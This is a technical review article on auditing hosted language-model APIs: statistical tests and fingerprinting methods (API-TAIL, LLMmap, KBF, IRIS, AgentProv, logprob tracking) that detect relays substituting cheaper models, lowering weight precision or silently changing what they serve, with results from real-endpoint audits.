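| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
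| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test's power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. The three settings with lower power all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. When a tenth of 200 requests are substituted, the batch contains about 20 substituted answers. For short Qwen answers, the test flags the endpoint only if at least eight answers in the batch score above 3, and most answers from such a similar model don't score that high. Doubling the requests to 400 raised the power from 33% to 62% for short answers from the third-party host, and from 69% to 93% for long ones.

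For long answers from Qwen's own platform, the test had zero power, and more requests did not help. The test detected the same substitute 69% of the time when another host served it, so the model alone can't explain the failure. The two hosts gave similar results for short answers, for which Mei and colleagues fixed the temperature. The results differed only when each host used its own default settings. One plausible explanation is that the platform's defaults keep unlikely tokens out of its answers, which would leave few for the test to find.

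The fitted temperature is essential to the method. In trials with one main substitute for each claimed model, scoring all answers at temperature 1 instead cut power to zero in three of the four combinations of claimed model and answer length. The fitting method also matters. Maximum likelihood, the usual statistical method, gives more weight to answers with more variable surprisal. It found almost the same temperatures as API-TAIL but left more high scores in honest batches with unusual settings. This doubled the threshold for long Qwen answers from 5 to 10 and cut power from 69% to about 6%. The auditor also needs the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, because using only the 20 most likely tokens cut power for long Qwen answers to 8%.

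An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took between two and eight minutes on one graphics processor. The auditor has to generate thousands of answers beforehand to set the threshold but, unlike in the rank test, does not have to generate local answers to the audit prompts.

### Why the earlier tests had zero power

Both earlier tests performed well in their designers' own trials. But when Mei and colleagues recalibrated them for a composite null, neither had any power against 10% substitution in short answers, mainly because each threshold then had to be high enough to pass every legitimate setup.

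Both older tests add up squared differences. If a provider replaces a tenth of its answers, the difference is a tenth as large as with a complete swap, and its square is a hundredth as large, so an MMD of 1.5 would shrink to 0.015. A change of temperature affects every answer. Gao and colleagues' test detected a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 in place of 1 at least 97% of the time. A threshold that lets such temperature changes pass will also let a small amount of substitution pass.

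The same thing happens with ranks. Suppose 20 of 200 answers come from a substitute so different that each of them outranks all 100 local answers. This adds about 0.67 to the Cramér–von Mises statistic, the most any substitute supplying 20 answers could add. A legitimate setting that raised the average rank of all 200 answers from 0.5 to 0.6 would add about 2.4. If the threshold is high enough to pass that setting, even the most different substitute would almost never set off the alarm when supplying only a tenth of the answers.

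The false-alarm rates fit this explanation. The calibration allowed up to 5% for each setup, but neither older test exceeded 0.5% on the real endpoints. This suggests that the thresholds were far higher than those endpoints required. API-TAIL had the same problem when Mei and colleagues removed its temperature adjustment.

How much this counts against the older tests depends on several disputable choices, the first being which setups count as legitimate. In the short-answer trials, the auditor requested a temperature of 0.5, but the thresholds also had to cover temperatures of 0.7 and 1, even though Mei and colleagues had excluded endpoints that seemed to ignore the temperature setting. An auditor who can choose the temperature, and has checked that the endpoint responds to it, could reasonably leave out 0.7 and 1, and the older tests might then recover some power. Mei and colleagues' check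 was rough, though, because it used 20 prompts and could show only that the setting had some effect, not that the host applied the exact value.

A narrow set of setups could also be unfair to providers. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the older tests with their published procedures and found that a changed system prompt alone caused false alarms in 67% of cases for Gao and colleagues' test and 53% for the rank test.

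Mei and colleagues combined the setups by giving each test one threshold, the highest that any legitimate setup required, and this choice is also open to question. In their 2024 audit, Gao and colleagues had instead compared each endpoint with both of their legitimate references separately, and flagged it only if it failed both comparisons. Under that rule, an auditor can catch a dishonest endpoint if it differs noticeably from the legitimate setup it most resembles. With a single threshold, the difference must be larger than any legitimate setup could cause, which is much harder to detect. The older tests might therefore have done better under Gao and colleagues' rule. But an honest host whose settings lay between those on the list, such as a temperature of 0.85 when the list had 0.7 and 1, could fail every comparison if the auditor sent enough requests.

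The older tests also ran in modified form, with Gao and colleagues' test using two answers per prompt instead of ten. Mei and colleagues ran a second check with ten answers of 50 tokens, closer to the original design, and it still had zero power when up to a quarter of the answers were substituted. That check covered only one claimed model and two substitutes, and again used a composite null. The older tests are much better suited to detecting a provider that replaces every answer, which none of these trials included.

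The 26 endpoints were only presumed "honest", since nobody outside the companies knows what they were running. Mei and colleagues selected them using the hosts' own descriptions and the temperature check. Including some of the endpoints they set aside would have made the false-alarm figures worse. One Gemma endpoint ignored the temperature setting but had no other known peculiarity, and API-TAIL flagged it in 13% of audits with long answers. A customer using that endpoint could not easily tell whether a flag was caused by substitution or an ignored setting.

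Of the three tests, only Gao and colleagues' can check a relay that sells a proprietary model, because it can use the official endpoint as the reference, while API-TAIL and the rank test need the model's weights. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also use official endpoints, but they have the model pick from a fixed list, such as numbers or colours, and compare how often each option comes up. Their audits take 250 requests and cost less than five cents for the four models they priced. They found that, for some models, small changes in settings could make an unchanged model fail.

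## Identifying which model answered

A customer who finds that a relay is not serving the claimed model will usually want to know which model it is serving instead. Gao and colleagues' test and others like it only check whether the claimed model is answering. Identifying which of several known models is answering requires reference answers from all of them.

Auditors usually identify a model by finding its closest match in a library of known models. Some model is always closest, so this method misidentifies any model missing from the library unless the auditor also rejects matches that are too distant. An auditor can therefore correctly conclude that an endpoint isn't serving the claimed model but misidentify the one it is serving.

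Both tasks rely on fingerprints, patterns of behaviour that distinguish one model from others. Most fingerprints are by-products of training, but developers insert some to prove that a model is theirs.

### Asking the model its name

Cai and colleagues found that asking an endpoint which model it runs reveals the model's family at best and is unreliable for its size or precision. A model cannot inspect its own weights. It gives the right name only if its training data or system prompt included it, but training data often include text generated by other companies' models. Hosts often choose the precision after training, so the training data are unlikely to include it.

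A system prompt can also override what a model learned in training about its identity. If a relay puts "You are Claude Opus 4.6" before every request, a substitute model may well say that it is Claude Opus 4.6.

### Inserted marks and signatures in the logits

To insert a fingerprint, a developer typically trains a model to answer a secret prompt in a way that no other model would. If someone else's service gives the same answer, the developer has evidence that it is running their model or a descendant of it. Miao and colleagues point out that such methods need the owner's cooperation, so an outside auditor cannot add a fingerprint to a model already in service. Inserted fingerprints are also a poor way to check that a model is unaltered, because they are designed to survive further training so that they can expose theft.

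*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for providers that agree to outside audits. The auditor assigns each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them more often when it summarises its reasoning for the user. The auditor can then count the listed words in a published summary to check which model wrote it. This does not establish which model wrote the answer, since a provider could use a different model for the summary.

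Logits contain a natural signature. In its last step, a model multiplies a list of internal numbers, h, by a fixed matrix of weights, W, to get the logits:

z = W h

W has a row for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, but h usually has only a few thousand numbers, so the logits cannot vary freely. In a toy model with three tokens and two internal numbers, the third logit might always be the sum of the first two, while in another it might always be their difference. Logits of 2, 1 and 3 could then come from the first model but not the second. Wang and colleagues cite a method by Yang and Wu that uses such patterns. However, an auditor needs more logits at a single position than h has numbers to see the pattern, and endpoints that return logprobs usually give at most 20, so an ordinary customer can do little with this method.

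### LLMmap

LLMmap, which Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, identifies models from the text of their answers. The auditor sends eight fixed prompts chosen to make models answer differently. Software converts the answers into a list of numbers and measures its distance from the list stored for each known model:

D = √(Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

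If the endpoint's list were (3, 4) and the library held model A at (3, 1) and model B at (9, 4), the distances would be 3 and 6, so LLMmap would choose A, the closer match. Real lists are much longer. According to Wang and colleagues, LLMmap can distinguish 42 model versions.

Auditors have also used LLMmap for verification, flagging an endpoint when the closest model in its library is not the claimed one. Its reliability for this purpose depends heavily on the library and the endpoint's settings. Zhang and colleagues, who studied shadow APIs, tested it on six endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged endpoints serving the claimed model 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added 16 production models to the library and found that LLMmap flagged five of them when each was compared with itself. An endpoint serving the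 claimed model fails whenever another model's entry is closer, so a library with many similar models makes false alarms more likely.

### Knowledge Boundary Fingerprinting

Fang and colleagues' method, Knowledge Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF), compares what models know instead of how they write. This verification test needs only text from the official endpoint and the suspect relay.

Most models give the same answers about well-known facts. When asked about very obscure facts, a model guesses, and its guess changes from one request to the next. For some facts between these extremes, a model keeps giving the same answer, but other models often give a different one. Such an answer can help identify the model even if it is wrong, as long as the model repeats it. In a trial with four models, each repeated its own answers to these questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave the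 same answers 44% to 79% of the time. For the most obscure questions, the models repeated their own answers 39% to 45% of the time.

The auditor finds questions by asking the official endpoint to propose little-known numerical facts in 15 subject areas, including chemistry, astronomy and programming. Each fact becomes a sentence with a blank to fill in. One question for GPT-5.4 is about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and the stored answer is 126°C. The auditor repeats each question under different settings and keeps it only if the answers agree. Boiling points must agree within 3 degrees, while the year a programming language came out must match exactly. The auditor can also drop any question that a small, cheap model answers the same way.

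Even the official endpoint sometimes departs from its stored answers, so the auditor measures how often this happens, a step called self-calibration. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fang and colleagues kept 224 questions, and about three of the answers (1.3%) changed when they asked again. The true rate could be higher, so they use the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, here about 4.4%, as the highest rate of disagreement they would expect from an honest endpoint, which they call p₀.

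The auditor then puts the same questions to the relay. If k of the n usable answers disagree with the stored ones, the p-value is the binomial probability of at least that many disagreements:

P(X ≥ k) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) p₀ʲ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ʲ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. KBF flags the relay if the p-value is below 0.05. With 224 answers and a p₀ of 4.4%, 15 disagreements give a p-value of about 0.07 and 16 give 0.04, so the relay fails if it disagrees on at least 16 answers, or 7%. One real relay selling Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on 5.4% and passed. Two others disagreed on 13.4% and 43.8% and failed.

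The formula treats every answer as independent, but KBF sends the questions in groups of up to ten, and one faulty request could spoil all the answers in a group. The p-values are therefore approximate.

Fang and colleagues tested KBF on all 240 pairings of a claimed model and a substitute, drawn from 16 production models in eight families. KBF detected the substitution in all 155 pairings where the substitute was in the same price tier as the claimed model or a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms when each of the 16 models was compared with itself. In September 2026, the researchers ran 28 more self-comparisons, 13 of them on newer models, again with no false alarms.

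The other 85 pairings had a substitute from a more expensive tier, and KBF missed 13 of them. A stronger model often correctly answers the questions that a weaker one gets right, so their answers agree more. In ten of the misses, the claimed model was GPT-4.1-nano, a budget model with only 109 usable questions. A relay would seldom gain from substituting a more expensive model, so these misses matter less to a customer worried about fraud.

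KBF is hard to fool by giving a model a false name. When Fang and colleagues told 15 other models that they were Claude Opus 4.6, each model's factual answers stayed consistent with its earlier ones. KBF also did not detect differences in precision among nine hosts, so it cannot be used to enforce a promise of 16-bit weights. A system prompt asking for approximate answers caused a false alarm for Kimi K2. The questions also go out of date. After about six months, GLM-5's disagreement with its own stored answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

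A relay that replaces only some answers is harder to catch. In simulations with stored answers, one round of questions detected a budget substitute 95% of the time only if the substitute handled at least 22% to 50% of requests, depending on the models. A second round lowered this threshold to 15% to 34%. For substitutes of a similar class to the claimed model, the threshold with two rounds was 22% to 55%.

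Fang and colleagues then audited real relays. On six platforms, they flagged seven of 28 endpoints. Six of the seven were selling Claude models, and they mark two of the seven as close to the threshold. Across all 11 platforms, they flagged 12 of 42 endpoints. No one outside the relays knows what those endpoints were running, and Fang and colleagues describe a flag as inconsistency with the reference, not proof of substitution.

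Prices provide some further evidence. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. KBF flagged the cheap version on five of them and the expensive version on one. One innocent explanation is that cheap relays resell subscriptions to coding agents, whose long system prompts might change the answers. That explanation looks weak, because KBF raised no false alarm when Fang and colleagues ran it through three such agents.

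### Random choices

People asked to pick a number from one to ten choose seven more often than chance would predict. Language models have similar habits, which differ from model to model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a test released in July 2026 that uses these habits. The auditor asks the model for short random strings, such as 16 coin flips or eight digits.

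IRIS converts each string into 179 measurements, including how often each symbol appears, which symbols follow which, and how long runs of the same symbol are. A fair coin flipped 16 times switches between heads and tails 7.5 times on average, whereas a model that switches too often might average 11. A classifier trained on strings from known models then estimates the probability that each model wrote the string.

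Several strings together give stronger evidence than one. Suppose the classifier is choosing between two models and gives model A probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 for three strings. Multiplying each model's probabilities gives about 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B, so A is about five times as likely. The software adds logarithms instead, which is equivalent. In a test on 17 commercial models, all of them in its library, IRIS named the right one 68% of the time from one string of eight digits and 98% of the time from 32 strings.

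IRIS can also test for partial substitution by counting strings that would be unusual for the claimed model. When a substitute supplied 30% of the answers, IRIS detected it 85% of the time with 80 requests and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That detection rate excludes 54 of the 272 pairings, including many between closely related models, because the two models' strings differed too little. IRIS also responds to factors other than a model's identity, since it distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that served the same open-weight model.

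Miao and colleagues' relay test from October 2026, distributional fingerprint auditing or DFA, uses choices from a fixed list instead. Its 250 requests are five prompts sent 50 times each. For every prompt, a chi-squared test compares the relay's choices with the official endpoint's. DFA then combines the five p-values with this formula:

T = (1/5) Σⱼ tan(π(½ − pⱼ)),  p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

The tangent gives very small p-values a lot of weight. If four prompts have a p-value of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.001, the combined p-value is 0.005. One revealing prompt is therefore enough to tell the models apart, even if they respond alike to the rest.

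The same answers can identify a substitute model. Suppose model A chooses "7" 80% of the time, model B chooses it 30% of the time, and the relay chooses it in eight replies out of ten. That result is about 200 times as likely if the relay is running A as if it is running B. In simulations with 16 models, Miao and colleagues picked the right substitute 63% of the time with one reply per prompt and 98% of the time with five. They drew the simulated replies from the same stored data they used as the library, so the model behind a live relay would probably be harder to identify.

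Simple instructions can easily change a model's random choices. When Miao and colleagues told DeepSeek Flash to answer directly, use lowercase or reply in a set format, DFA accepted the unchanged model in at most 1% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time under minor changes.

Fang and colleagues compared several tests under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added reference text. They used five models, which gave 30 trials with honest endpoints and 60 with substitutes.

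| Test | False alarms (of 30) | Substitutes caught (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 29 | 60 |

Fang and colleagues designed both KBF and the trials, and the other tests might do better if their references were collected under the relay's settings. An outside auditor often can't match those settings, though, because the relay's system prompt is hidden. A question about a boiling point also helps because few system prompts are likely to change the answer.

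### Choosing tools

AgentProv, the test designed by Wang and colleagues, works for models that act through software tools, for example by sending an email or adding a calendar event. Some services pass on only the model's choice of tool and discard the accompanying text, which leaves little for a test like LLMmap to analyse.

The auditor presents 20 situations, each with several tools that would work equally well. A request to schedule a meeting, for example, might come with three calendar tools from different companies. The wording favours none of them, and their order changes at random. The auditor sends 50 requests per situation, and the fingerprint is the share for which the model chose each tool. AgentProv adds up the squared differences between the endpoint's shares and the reference's, then shuffles the labels, as Gao and colleagues do, to see whether the total could be due to chance.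 If the reference chooses Gmail 80% of the time and Outlook 20%, while the endpoint chooses them 30% and 70%, that situation contributes 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 before scaling.

AgentProv told apart the two models in all 630 pairs drawn from 36 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, and in all 36 pairs drawn from nine OpenAI models. It never reported a difference when comparing one of these models with itself. An audit takes 1,000 requests and typically costs less than a dollar.

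Wang and colleagues then ran five small models with each of three added system prompts (a single space, a short sentence and a longer customer-service prompt), without changing the weights. In these 15 trials, Gao and colleagues' test raised ten false alarms (67%) and the rank test raised eight (53%), which are the high rates mentioned earlier. AgentProv raised one (7%), for Gemma-3-1B, which changed the format of its tool requests under the longest prompt. Fifteen trials are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the gap between AgentProv and the older tests is large.

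On nine real endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven, while Gao and colleagues' test accepted one and the rank test accepted two. Token counts suggested that five of the nine had hidden system prompts, which could explain many of the older tests' rejections. But nobody knows what the endpoints were serving, so AgentProv may also have missed some real changes. It is weak against partial substitution. In one trial, it accepted an endpoint where GPT-5.4-mini answered 60% of the requests meant for GPT-5.4.

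Wang and colleagues also trained a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices. The copy passed in situations it had trained on but failed in new ones. A relay could similarly learn to recognise any test prompts that are published. AgentProv and KBF both let the auditor generate new questions and keep them private.

### The audit of shadow APIs

The best-known attempt to identify the models behind real relays is an audit by Zhang and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, published in March 2026 and later revised. They found 17 services in 187 papers and tested three, chosen because they were popular, publicly accessible and offered all the model families in the study. Of the 24 endpoints they tested, eight at each service, 11 failed (45.83%). Summaries often put the 17 services and the 45.83% failure rate side by side, as Wang and colleagues do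 in their introduction, which makes it sound as though all 17 services were tested.

Zhang and colleagues ran the tests between September and December 2025 and do not name the services. The table shows which model LLMmap found closest to each endpoint. "Distant" means that the closest model was the claimed one, but the endpoint was more than 1.25 times as far from it as the official endpoint was.

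| Claimed model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5-mini | Distant | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Match |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Distant | Match | Match |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Distant | Gemma-2-9B |
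| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

Some of the mismatches look like cheating. At service H, the endpoint for GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and did much worse than the official endpoint on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Two endpoints for DeepSeek-Reasoner resembled DeepSeek's model without extended reasoning, and the one at service A scored 39 percentage points below the official endpoint on AIME.

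But four of the 11 mismatches point to a larger or newer model than the customer ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A relay would not normally save money that way. It may have had spare access to the other model, or LLMmap may have mistaken one model for a related one.

The two GPT-5 endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the official endpoint on AIME, which is puzzling because a nine-billion-parameter model should have done far worse. Qwen2.5-7B, which is of similar size, scored 3% when Zhang and colleagues tested it separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the claimed model on standard tests. It seems more plausible that GLM-4-9B was just the closest entry in the library, since the distances were 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 for the official GPT-5. These endpoints differed from the official one in some way, but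 the fingerprint doesn't identify the difference.

Some endpoints performed much worse than the official service even though their fingerprints matched. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's official service and about 37% through all three relays. On a legal test, its scores were 40 to 43 points lower through the relays. Safety researchers using the relays would also have underestimated how harmful the model's answers were on one set of harmful requests disguised by a known technique. The official endpoint's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the relays' scored about 0.67.

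Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the relays ran the real Gemini but cut its thinking budget, the amount of text it may generate to reason before answering. Their AIME data fit this poorly. The standard deviation of token counts was about 8,200 at the official endpoint and between 6,100 and 16,500 at the relays, so the model apparently still reasoned at length on some problems. The three relays' MedQA answers also agreed with the official ones at almost identical rates, between 49.57% and 49.65%. This suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or the same software fault, but Zhang and colleagues say performance data cannot establish it.

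They note several limits to the findings. The study covers 17 services at one point in a fast-changing market, and four have since closed. A fingerprint cannot show whether a substitute is a compressed, retrained or different version of a model, or rule out hidden changes to the prompt. A match means only that the test found no evidence of substitution, because a good enough imitation could pass. But elsewhere they write that when an endpoint's fingerprint matches a model other than the one on sale, "the evidence establishes a deceptive model claim". That is too strong for the GPT-5 endpoints, where the test scores contradict the match, and for the four endpoints that seemed to be serving something better than the customer had ordered.

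## Detecting lower precision and silent updates

A host can run the right model and still deliver less than the customer paid for, by storing the weights in fewer bits than it promised or by changing something after the customer's last check. Either change usually affects the answers less than a different model would, and the tests described so far often miss it. Gao and colleagues' test and the rank test could not reliably detect 8-bit weights, and KBF showed no difference between hosts that used different precisions.

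### Rounding one weight

Suppose the weights in one block of a model lie between −0.7 and 0.7, and one of them is 0.234. A simple 4-bit scheme allows 15 evenly spaced values in that range, 0.1 apart, so 0.234 rounds to 0.2. An 8-bit scheme allows 255 values, about 0.0055 apart, and the same weight rounds to 0.2315. The software stores only a small whole number for each weight (2 in the first case, 42 in the second) and one step size for the whole block. Engineers call the 8-bit version INT8. FP8 also uses 8 bits but spaces its values more closely near zero.

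Rounding moves nearly every weight a little, some up and some down. Each logit is a sum of thousands of products, so many of the errors cancel out. If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, rounding might turn these into 2.02, 0.99 and 0.01, which raises the first token's probability from 66.5% to 67.1%. A different model might make the second token the most likely and give the first a probability of only 24%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an auditor who counted how often the first token appeared would need nine answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the different model, but about 46,000 to detect the rounding. Real tests need fewer answers because they combine many tokens and prompts, but detecting rounding still takes far more answers than detecting a different model.

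### Precision from text alone

Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of its rounded copy. They used four open models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, each rounded to FP8 and to INT8, with 10,000 training answers per version. Across 32 combinations of model, format and classifier, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers had earlier used the same kind of classifier to distinguish unrelated models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time.

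Benchmark scores were not much more useful. The table shows average scores for the original weights, then for FP8. MMLU covers general knowledge, GSM8K and MATH cover mathematics, and GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 62.3 | 65.4 → 61.6 | 20.4 → 15.2 | 22.6 → 20.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2 → 77.8 | 88.4 → 87.5 | 35.6 → 35.6 | 29.6 → 33.2 |
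| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9 → 71.9 | 81.8 → 79.5 | 33.3 → 32.6 | 28.8 → 27.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.2 → 82.0 | 86.8 → 86.9 | 37.4 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 31.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1 → 58.7 | 36.0 → 32.3 | 9.0 → 7.6 | 21.6 → 22.7 |

The FP8 version scored at least as high in seven of the 20 comparisons, and many of the other gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. Llama 3 8B seems to be an exception, with a drop of five points on MATH. However, the reported standard deviation for its FP8 version on that test is exactly zero across a reported four runs at a temperature of 0.5. Four identical scores are unlikely, so the FP8 score may come from a single run.

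An auditor also has to rule out other causes of a low score. A host that doesn't disclose its temperature can attribute the score to that setting. Checking whether greedy outputs match exactly doesn't identify the cause either, because none of the commercial services' outputs matched the ones Cai and colleagues generated locally.

Their classifiers had to judge one answer at a time, though, and a single answer can't reveal that a token's probability has risen by half a percentage point. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests, repeating prompts from a fixed set. It converts the answers into lists of numbers and measures how far the new batch is from an earlier one. When the researchers switched a local copy of Qwen2.5-14B from 16-bit weights to INT8, the monitor flagged the change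 at its next hourly check. It had a baseline from the same endpoint before the change, which a customer who arrives after a host has rounded the weights doesn't have.

### Why the model and the probe matter

IRIS, the test based on random strings, gives more evidence about precision. Zhang and colleagues, who designed it, used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well it separated hosts of the same open-weight model. The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random string from one host higher than a random string from the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

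| Model | First host (advertised format) | Second host (advertised format) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepInfra (4-bit) | Novita (FP8) | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepInfra (FP8) | Novita (16-bit) | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepInfra (FP8) | Together (FP8) | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Novita (16-bit) | WandB (16-bit) | 0.53 |
| Mistral Nemo | DeepInfra (FP8) | DekaLLM (FP8) | 1.00 |

IRIS does not measure precision, although the first and fourth rows alone would suggest that it does. Two Llama hosts that both advertised FP8 were as easy to tell apart as an FP8 host and a 16-bit one, and two FP8 hosts of Mistral Nemo were the easiest of all. Zhang and colleagues attribute the Mistral Nemo result to differences in software. An auditor who found an AUC of 0.97 between two hosts could conclude that they served the model differently, but not that one of them used fewer bits.

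Zhang and colleagues also ran a simple text classifier on answers that Gao and colleagues had released. For Llama 3 70B, it separated the 4-bit and INT8 versions from the 16-bit original almost perfectly, with AUCs of 1.00 and 0.99. For Llama 3 8B, the AUCs were 0.53 and 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Cai and colleagues had similarly found that Gao and colleagues' test had little power to detect INT8 versions of smaller models, and more power with larger ones.

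This is hard to reconcile with the failure of Cai and colleagues' classifiers on a 70-billion-parameter Llama in the same INT8 format. Cai and colleagues used different prompts and a temperature of 0.6, whereas Gao and colleagues sampled at 1. There are also several ways to round a model to 8 bits. The near-perfect scores may partly reflect some other difference in how the 70B answers were produced. A control comparison between 16-bit and 32-bit weights gave an AUC of 0.37, well below the 0.5 expected from two nearly identical models, so the measurements are evidently noisy.

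The choice of probe also mattered. The same text classifier could not identify which of nine commercial hosts had written an ordinary answer. It was right 13% of the time for the larger model and 9% for the smaller, while guessing would be right 11% of the time. Random strings distinguished most pairs of hosts, although telling two hosts apart is easier than choosing among nine.

### When the developer tests other hosts

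Customers usually care about precision because they fear that lowering it makes answers worse, and a model's developer is well placed to measure answer quality directly. Moonshot began publishing such tests of its open-weight Kimi models after users complained that some hosts' versions of Kimi K2 handled tools badly.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and records when the model decides to call a tool. It then compares these decisions with those of Moonshot's own service:

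F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of requests where both services call a tool, FP the number where only the host does, and FN the number where only Moonshot does. If the counts are 1,000, 200 and 300, the F1 score is 80%. A second measure is the share of the host's tool calls that follow the required format.

Repeated runs on Moonshot's service don't fully agree, because the model samples its tokens at random. Agreement averaged 84% for the September 2025 version, K2-0905, with a low of 82.71%, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. For K2 Thinking, the average was 76% and the pass mark 73%. The results for K2-0905 on 15 November 2025 were as follows.

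| Host or software | F1 | Correctly formatted calls |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra, Fireworks, Infinigence, NovitaAI, SiliconFlow | 80% or more | 99.8% to 100% |
| Chutes | 80% or more | 96.7% |
| vLLM (software run directly) | 80% or more | 76.0% |
| AtlasCloud, Baseten, SGLang (software run directly), Together, Volc | 80% or more | 72% to 73% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Nebius's version called a tool 644 times, about half as often as Moonshot's. On K2 Thinking, NovitaAI narrowly failed with 72.22% and Chutes failed with 68.10%, after calling tools almost twice as often as the official service.

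A low score doesn't show what caused it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran K2-0905 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and got only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The weights were correct, but vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued the user's text instead. vLLM also inserted stray code into the prompt wherever an earlier message was empty, and discarded tool calls whose labels had a slightly unusual form.

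After fixes to the model's prompt template, the F1 score rose to 83.57%, about what Moonshot's service gets when compared with itself. But only 76% of the calls had the right format, mainly because the model sometimes called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that restricts which tokens the model can choose, and vLLM had no equivalent. Five other entries in the November results scored 72% to 73% on format, and they may have lacked such a component too. If so, their format scores reflected the software around the model, and their weights could have been correct.

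Moonshot has since expanded the project into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it released with its K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks:

| Check | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Hosts that don't enforce the required settings, such as temperature |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in handling images, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing varied images for the model |
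| AIME 2025 | Faults that build up over long answers, including damage from quantization |
| Tool calls | The F1 and format problems described above |
| SWE-Bench | Failures in complete programming tasks |

A host must pass the first check before the benchmarks begin. Running everything in sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot publishes its own scores for comparison, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts. It has not released the SWE-Bench check, which depends on a private testing environment.

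The settings check comes first because Moonshot found that wrong decoding settings caused a "significant portion" of the odd benchmark scores users reported. In response, it fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 on its own service when the model is reasoning. Other differences between hosts remained after extensive testing, and Moonshot calls them widespread.

Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, and Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* uses an outside evaluation to promote the official service. Outsiders can partly check Moonshot's work because it has published half of the tool-call requests. EvalScope, a separate testing package, replays them against any host and reports the same F1 metric. Moonshot treats the official service's responses as correct, so a host that used tools more sensibly would score lower for doing so.

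### Tracking log probabilities

An auditor who only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed can compare its current answers with its past ones. This avoids many of the false alarms that legitimate settings can cause, because a hidden system prompt or unusual temperature affects both sets of answers equally. But an endpoint that has served the wrong model from the start will pass.

Logprob tracking, the method that Chauvin and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, needs very little from the endpoint. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the logprobs of the likeliest candidates. After repeating this, the auditor averages the logprobs for each candidate and compares the averages from two periods:

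S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token *i*'s average logprobs in the two periods, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. If three tokens' averages move from −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 to −0.44, −1.36 and −2.40, S is 0.03. If a token drops off the list of most likely candidates, the method gives it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher. To see whether S could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the requests between the two periods, as in Gao and colleagues' test.

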